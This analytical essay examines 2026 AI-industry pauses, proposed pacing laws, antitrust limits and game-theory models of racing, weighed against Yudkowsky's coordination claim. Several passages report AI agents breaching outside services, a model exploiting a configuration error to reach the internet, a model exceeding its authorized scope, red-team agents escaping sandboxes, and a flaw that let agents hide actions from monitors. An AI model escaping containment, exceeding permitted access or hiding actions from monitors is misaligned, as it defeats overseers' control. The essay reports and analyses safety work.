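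Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing "made little sense back then", because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about experiments, but the letter also proposed that companies and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety rules and have outsiders audit them. This did not require stronger models, and Amodei was still asking for common standards three years later.

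Until 2026 the companies reported only short delays for safety. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about a week in February 2025. It delayed Claude Opus 3.5, which it had planned to release in 2024, for much longer. Amodei eventually said only that the model would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He gave no safety reason, and said the hardest parts of building a model are usually things like software development. AI models often run late, so a missed date by itself is poor evidence of caution.

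### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported longer and more frequent pauses. The table lists them roughly in order.

| What stopped | How long | Trigger | What went on meanwhile | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos (Anthropic) | February to June | Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for the public | Anthropic sold other new models, including Opus 4.7 | Anyone, from the announcement in April; before that, only Anthropic |
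| RL training of models meant for release (OpenAI) | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Work on the security of research systems | OpenAI |
| Largest planned RL run (OpenAI) | Until 28 August, from an unknown date | The same | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI |
| Outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments (Anthropic) | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Probably its models' breaches of real organizations during tests | Training in other environments | The outside testers for the evaluations; Anthropic for the rest |
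| Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models (OpenAI) | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | A research model got limited internet access | Attempts by OpenAI's agents to break out of the new containment | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Planned for October, still on hold on 18 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Frontier training, from 1 October | Anyone can see that the model is not on sale; the planned date comes from the press |
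| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic | Releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, and METR's embedded staff if they check |
| Use of each new frontier model for capability research (Anthropic) | 14 days per model | Concern that AI is speeding up AI research | Safety work with the new model | Anthropic, and METR's embedded staff if they check |
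| General release of some newer models (Anthropic) | Until classifiers against misuse improve | Risk of misuse | Sales of existing models | Anthropic |

If these announcements are true, at least one AI company has now paused. By the standard set earlier, a pause counts as restraint if an outside assessor confirms it or if outsiders can see the setback. The holds on Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra come closest to meeting it, because customers had to go without the models. No outsider has publicly confirmed any of the pauses in training.

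### What OpenAI stopped, and when it started again

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code. The agents in that attack also hacked four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, partly because of the early evidence about Astra.

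After the two weeks, OpenAI resumed some smaller runs but not the largest one. It said it wanted to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It started the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers less than a week later. We can't tell how long the large run was delayed without knowing when it would otherwise have begun.

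The September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For 22 days, then, OpenAI was training its most capable models again while the public apparently still thought it had stopped, which suggests that outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping to a pause.

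During the 11 days, OpenAI moved training and evaluation into an offline environment and had teams of agents try to escape from it. The Tribune reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that popular web software uses, would have let an attacker run code on other people's machines. OpenAI fixed what the agents found and concluded that the agents had no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

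This is the best evidence so far that a short pause can make an AI company safer. It also answers Amodei's old question about what to do with the time, at least for security. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

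OpenAI later said that the September pause had what The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) calls "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than this suggests. In early September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing a training run if it can use the idle chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the shortage began before the incident that led to the pause, so it does not account for the decision to pause.

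### Anthropic's hold on Mythos

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months, the longest pause in the table. The blog Tech Trenches, which is skeptical of all these pauses, quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Despite the pause, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

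A company that holds back a release gives up sales, but it doesn't necessarily slow its research. Its staff can still use the model to build the next one, and the chips that would have served customers may be available for that work. The hold on Mythos therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money for safety, but it is little evidence of whether the company's internal AI capabilities grew more slowly.

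### The delayed training run and the 14-day rule

Anthropic's delay of pretraining affects research directly. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI. Anthropic will wait longer if he isn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January.

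According to Mathur, Anthropic is using the time to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and to replace outside software with its own. It is also improving the data and reinforcement learning environments that shape its models' behavior. Before adopting a significant new algorithm, the company now assesses whether models trained with it would still be safe and possible to monitor.

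Anthropic had disclosed the delay before 30 November. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October and quoted by Tech Trenches, the company said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". It said it did so to protect the model's weights from theft, and the November essay adds alignment as a reason. Anthropic had not yet announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, so its safety framework probably did not force the decision.

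That makes the delay better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses, each of which followed an accident. But the Hugging Face attack did partly prompt the delay. In September Amodei had given it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and had urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the internet.

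His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the 14-day rule addresses this. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The rule gives staff some time to notice problems with a model before they use it to help develop the next one.

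The rule slows research very little. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would make capability research 10% faster than the old one. Researchers who must use the old model for 14 more days lose 1.4 days of progress. Under the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei recommends for the industry, they would lose 6 to 9 days. The loss grows as each model improves more on the last, so the rule would matter more if AI research began to accelerate sharply.

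Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work, and that Amodei does not say anyone will check what staff do with the model during the 14 days. Some work is also hard to classify. For example, a better way to find out why a model fails at a task could help align the next model and also make it more capable. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge such cases. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end the rule without breaking a promise.

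### How much is six weeks?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough answer. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on it, so six weeks are worth

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points.

The models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September were two points apart, or a little over seven weeks of progress at that rate. Losing six weeks could therefore erase most of a lead that size. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses in training add up to about one point of progress.

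These figures are upper limits, because they assume all progress stops during a pause. Anthropic has postponed only the first stage of training for one model, and can keep improving its existing models through RL training. The loss from the delay would exceed 1.6 points only if it held up a model much better than the trend.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead that size. But it is less than a quarter of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and that pause would have applied to every company. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would need about 9 to 17 six-week delays to gain that much time.

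### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

A single delay does not change a company's pace after it resumes work, and Anthropic has been getting faster. METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches' summary of the findings, about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly AI that helped researchers rather than AI working alone.

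At twice the old speed, the delay is far too short to cancel the acceleration. A company that stopped completely for six weeks of the year would make as much progress in the other 46 as it used to make in 92, which is 77% faster than the year before. Even at the bottom of METR's range, it would be 15% faster. Anthropic has therefore moved more slowly than it could have, but probably not more slowly than it did before.

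METR's estimate covers only tasks with a clear measure of success. METR also found the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret. Tech Trenches, whose author programs with Claude every day, doubts that the products improved at anything like this rate. In March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and left it there for about a month. A director at the chip company AMD went through 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the model's visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600.

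These complaints are consistent with METR. The default setting determines how much computing power Anthropic uses for each customer, and the company can lower it while its best model, running at full effort, keeps improving. The complaints show that customers cannot easily judge whether a company has slowed down, because its product can get worse while its research speeds up.

METR stopped collecting evidence before November, when pretraining would have begun, so its estimate can't show what effect the delay had. Repeating the measurement in 2027 could show that effect.

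### The skeptics' case

Skeptics argue first that nobody can check the dates. Outsiders never saw the original schedule for Anthropic's next model and won't see when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded staff could probably confirm the dates. Until they do, it is reasonable to believe the delay is real but not to rely on its exact length.

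They also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. So the pretraining delay cost Anthropic little or no revenue in 2026. Most of the cost should come in 2027, because the delayed model will be ready later than it otherwise would have been. Amodei's idea of pacing also allowed releases to continue. He defined it as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm that a company has done so.

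The timing of the announcements has also raised suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic called on the major AI companies to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed confidential papers for its share offering days before, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Tech Trenches called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it applied only if every rival did the same. It also found that each of Anthropic's warnings that year came close to a product launch or financing event.

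Some of this would happen by chance. If a company has ten launches and financing events spread evenly over a year, 210 of the 365 days, or 58%, fall within ten days of one. A warning on a random date would therefore look suspicious more often than not, and Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone chose the dates. In any case, the November delay differs from the June offer because Anthropic did not make the delay depend on what its rivals do.

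The skeptics' most striking evidence is Anthropic's share price, which rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to WPXI. Investors might have been expected to sell if the delay had sacrificed a valuable lead. But MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced those funds to buy. The shares were up only about 7% in the morning, and the later rise is consistent with buying by index funds. OpenAI also published its own call for limits on AI that day, and investors may have hoped that Anthropic's main competitor would slow down as well.

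The rise in the share price on 30 November can't measure what the delay cost. In October, before the shares had a market price, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anyone who bought shares on 19 November, the first day of trading, could already have taken it into account. The rise may reflect what investors thought of the rest of the essay, or of the index.

The reply to the skeptics is that Anthropic gave up part of a real lead. Amodei writes that the company has done so "at many points" to follow its mission. The evidence is better for Mythos than for the training run. Anthropic could have sold Mythos widely but did not do so for months, while its competitors kept working. For the training run, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", but nobody can see yet whether they did. And the estimate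 of what Anthropic lost on Mythos comes from Amodei himself, who made it while defending the company against critics.

The pauses have all been temporary, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would, he objects only to stopping alone. But he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and those reasons would apply even if everyone else stopped.

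## Has any agreement slowed the race?

OpenAI and Anthropic each briefly paused some of their own work in 2026, but each acted alone. Item 4 of *AGI Ruin* is about all the powerful actors holding back together. Yudkowsky thought this would delay the danger but not remove it, because weaker actors would catch up. Testing that claim requires knowing how quickly weaker developers catch up and whether the strongest ones have ever held back together.

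### How quickly rivals catch up

Item 4 forecast that five other actors would have the power to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining it. So far we can test that forecast only on models that lack that power.

GPT-4 was clearly the strongest model available when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that did about as well on common benchmarks. Five rivals had caught up within 21 months, which is close to what Yudkowsky had forecast for a far more dangerous ability.

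The leaders have stayed close together since then. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026 were about seven weeks of progress apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Financial Times report cited in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), Google had fallen behind, but its four latest Gemini models now compete with its rivals' at the top of industry benchmarks. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. Few organizations can afford that, which limits how many can lead.

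A slowdown by the leading developers doesn't stop others from following a few months later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, despite China's shortage of advanced chips. Amodei estimates a slightly longer American lead of 6 to 12 months, still well under the list's two years.

These comparisons may make the followers look stronger than they are, since a developer can train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks. A company with a dangerous model might also keep it private, which would make it harder to copy.

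### Would the followers slow down too?

All these lags come from a period when the leaders were racing, publishing some of their methods and selling access to their best models. Item 4 relies on chips and algorithms improving, and the leaders produce much of that improvement. If they held back, the followers might slow down as well.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. They can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), use efficiency gains that American companies have proven, buy the same training environments more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this, so following closely shortens their lag by about seven months.

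The effect of an American slowdown would then depend on its form. If American companies held each finished model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a company back less than one might expect.

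A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, which makes models effectively 9 times larger. Halving a company's computing power would set it back by

ln 2 / ln 9 ≈ 0.32 years,

or a little under four months. That is more than half of a lead of six or seven months, but not all of it. The true loss would probably be larger, because researchers with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments to find better algorithms.

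ChinaTalk acknowledges counterarguments to each step. Nobody has seen Chinese companies work without American models to learn from, so the figure of 13 to 14 months is a guess. The analysis is also about keeping a lead over China, and a follower 14 months behind still arrives eventually, as Yudkowsky said. The strongest point against him is that the delay could be longer than today's lags suggest.

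### What AI companies' employees asked for in July

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement addressed to the US government. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't exist yet.

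The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Zhao's signature is a small sign of change at Meta, whose lab Yudkowsky used in 2022 as his example of open disdain for AGI safety.

The signatories agreed on very little beyond the text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

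### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In September, Amodei went further than the employees by saying that companies must actually slow down. He proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

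He did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. The Indian Express reported that he also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation. These policies address item 4 directly because they make it more expensive for a follower to catch up. They may also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

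Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, did too, and also counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it benefits when they all race.

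Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, and in November he told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He said that AI models increasingly help Google to build their successors, the development that most worried Amodei, but added that people would continue to oversee the process. After reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, voiced concern about society handing itself over to AI. Neither Wang's remark nor Musk's agreement included a promise to act.

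### Five principles for a law

By November Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures would not be enough, and he set out what a federal law should contain. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the five principles in detail:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
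- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. The regulator could extend the wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- Companies would either limit the computing power they devote to greater capability, or stop training and deploying models above set levels of capability until they had adequate safeguards.

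Amodei prefers the capability levels to a limit on computing power and would let an agency set those levels. He also wants the states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The waiting period would delay a company's progress by only about a week per model if each new model made research 10% faster. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, also thought the wait was too short, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt the idea of approving models one at a time, because scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then carry on as before with official approval.

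Their objection applies most to the fifth principle. A regulator can't sensibly enforce a rule requiring adequate safeguards for superhuman AI if it can't recognize them, and no company has yet explained how to do so. A regulator could still refuse permission until somebody does, which would slow development a great deal. Amodei leaves that choice to the agency.

Anthropic's lobbying has also made people doubt that it wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the company had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it. Amodei now says that getting as much of his five principles as possible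 passed into law will be one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills, and suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes to see whether Anthropic supports it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that people should limit how much smarter than themselves they allow AI to become. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in the safeguards and as their own abilities grew. Altman called this an unnatural position for someone who loves technological acceleration, but said "I love people more", as Mint reported.

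A limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed as a way to compare developers. A language model reads a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N, its perplexity is

exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

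A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

A limit on perplexity would count gains in efficiency that a limit on computing power would miss. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a company could stay under a fixed limit on chips and still build stronger models every year. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, made this point in favor of OpenAI's idea, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

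Different companies' scores are hard to compare, though. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the sum of the negative logarithms is 240 for both. One company's software cuts the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 100. The first model's perplexity is exp(2.0), or about 7.4, and the second's is exp(2.4), or about 11. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but companies would still need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

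Perplexity also doesn't capture a lot of progress. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models had improved in that time mainly through later training and step-by-step reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that improvement. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might slow development more now. But Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a regulator could know a model's perplexity without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

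To make this proposal, OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing measurements that show competitors how far its pretraining has come. Altman hopes the field will agree to common limits, but OpenAI has not specified any or said who would enforce them.

### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators.

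The United States and China agreed a few days earlier to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks about superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. It also hardly counts against Yudkowsky, who had ruled out only deep cooperation between the two countries before any AI disaster. The channel falls short of deep cooperation, and it came after the attack on Hugging Face.

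California's SB 53 is binding, but it only requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and it does not limit how fast they develop AI. Congress has done less. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump in dismissing calls for regulation. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House could resist it.

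Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest bill in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

| Agreement or proposal | Does it limit speed? | Does it bind anyone? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement (July) | No; it calls for the tools to do so | No | There is nothing to verify yet |
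| Amodei's three steps (September) | Yes, if companies or governments agree on limits | No; Anthropic and OpenAI promised only the evaluators | Partly, through the evaluators |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (September) | Yes | Not unless Congress passes it | Depends on how the government enforces it |
| US–China talks and incident channel (September) | No | No company | Only by the two governments |
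| White House accord (September) | No | No | Partly, through outside auditors |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November) | Yes, once somebody sets them | No | Poorly, because companies measure perplexity differently |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Yes | Not unless Congress passes them | Yes, if auditors and evaluators get full access |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | Yes, large developers | The published framework, but not everything done under it |

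The measures in the table that would limit the speed of AI development are all still proposals, and no government or company has agreed to any of them. But the US government can act quickly when it chooses to. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

### Two kinds of race

Companies that say they want to slow down but don't may be insincere, or they may mean it but fear that their rivals will continue. A small table with invented numbers shows the difference. Each number shows how much one company values an outcome.

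| This company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company values a lead more than shared safety. Racing earns it one more point whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, 2 instead of 1 if the rival races). If both companies think like this, both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if they both slowed down.

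In the assurance game, the company values shared safety more than a lead, and its best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If it believes the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better if p is above one half. If there are five rivals and the plan works only if all of them slow down, the company would need to think each one is about 87% likely to do so, judging them independently, because 0.87⁵ is about one half. Trust alone might therefore be enough to get two companies to slow down, but probably not a whole industry.

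The companies' statements mostly describe an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it could see its rivals doing the same. The employees wrote about the pressure not to slow down alone, and OpenAI complains that it can't tell whether its competitors are equally careful. If this account is accurate, better information might be enough to slow the race.

However, companies can make statements like these without giving anything up. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits if its rivals slow down, so it too would call for everyone to be careful. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic's delay of its next model and OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores both gave something to competitors, and both fit the assurance game better. Anthropic's October bill fits the prisoner's dilemma, and so does Kavukcuoglu's "priority zero", although he may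 simply doubt that anyone else will slow down.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. That would make it more worthwhile for a company to be careful even when its rivals aren't. But the effect is stronger when the careful company leads, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices.

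If even one important developer prefers a lead to a joint slowdown, information about the others won't be enough, because that developer would race while it watched them slow down. Somebody would have to penalize it for racing. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than one point makes slowing the better choice. This is the best argument for a law over a voluntary accord, and Amodei makes a version of it when he says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. But an American law would not reach Chinese developers.

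### Why the companies can't simply sign a contract

American competition law makes it harder for the companies to promise each other to slow down, which is the obvious solution to an assurance game. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a promise by competitors to limit their output.

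If a court decided that limiting output was the agreement's only purpose, it would treat the agreement as automatically illegal, and the companies probably couldn't defend it by showing that it made people safer. If the limit was part of a genuine collaboration, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight think an agreement to slow down together would look much worse than one to fund safety research jointly while each company chose its own schedule. But the second agreement doesn't give companies the assurance they need that their rivals will slow down too.

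One case the firm cites closely resembles an agreement among AI companies to slow down for safety. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver from antitrust rules. An administration that had just signed an accord with the companies might not sue them for being careful, but Holland & Knight also lists private lawsuits and directors' duties to shareholders as risks.

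Some useful steps avoid the problem because they require no agreement with a competitor. A company can delay its own model, admit evaluators or publish its own test results, and Congress can impose the same limit on every company. This may be one reason the companies have acted separately and then asked for legislation. It doesn't fully excuse them, because they could have asked for a waiver years earlier.

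### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

Six months after Yudkowsky published his list, the researcher Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing its development too quickly. Many assumed this would require nearly impossible global coordination, or that anyone who tried it would lose an arms race. Grace thought neither assumption had received much scrutiny.

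She pointed out that people have often held back from technologies with obvious value to someone, such as human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Much of this restraint came from researchers' own norms, public distaste and national regulations, and it didn't require a world government. She also argued that a partial slowdown was still worth having.

She also questioned the arms race itself. If an AI system is likely to kill everyone, including whoever builds it, a company gains nothing by building it first. Racing is then the worse choice whatever its rivals do, so a company that understands its own interests would stop without assurance that they will stop too.

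The events of 2026 support Grace's view that opinion can change. The heads of competing companies publicly agreed that they should go more slowly, which would have seemed very unlikely in 2022. Her analogies are weaker, because none of the technologies on her list had attracted investment close to Alphabet's $205 billion in a single year, and because few of the AI companies' leaders believe that winning would be suicidal. Amodei, for example, still sees something to gain from winning because he expects to be able to build AI safely.

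### What Yudkowsky called for later

Yudkowsky has asked for an international agreement since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the common belief that he thought coordination pointless. In a Time article explaining why he hadn't signed the call for a six-month pause, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track chip sales and be willing to destroy a data center that broke the agreement. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares argued for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

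His proposal in Time addresses the problem from item 4 with a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training, which governments would lower over the years as algorithms improved. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, the ceiling has to fall by two-thirds a year to keep the strongest permitted model from improving. A limit of 10,000 chips would become about 1,100 after two years and about 41 after five. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips fairly easily, but a small group could hide 41. An agreement that limits only large projects can therefore work only for a limited time, as item 4 implies.

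A halt in frontier research would also slow the improvement in algorithms, so the limit on chips might not have to fall nearly so fast. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the limit after five years would be about 1,300 chips. The time an agreement would gain depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured during a halt.

### The verdict on item 4

The weak reading of the coordination claim is that if all the powerful actors hold back, weaker ones will still reach the dangerous level, only later. Nothing so far contradicts this reading, but it has not really been tested. Chinese developers are only months behind despite a shortage of chips, and more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to match an earlier model. The only evidence against this reading would be years in which the powerful actors held back and nobody caught up, and no such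 period has begun.

The strong reading, that the delay would last only about two years, cannot be tested yet. Rivals have matched the leader's ordinary models within about two years, so the forecast behind that figure looks good so far. But those models could not destroy the world, and their makers were not holding back. ChinaTalk argues that followers depend on the leaders, which gives some reason to expect a longer delay. The coordination claim as a whole has partly held.

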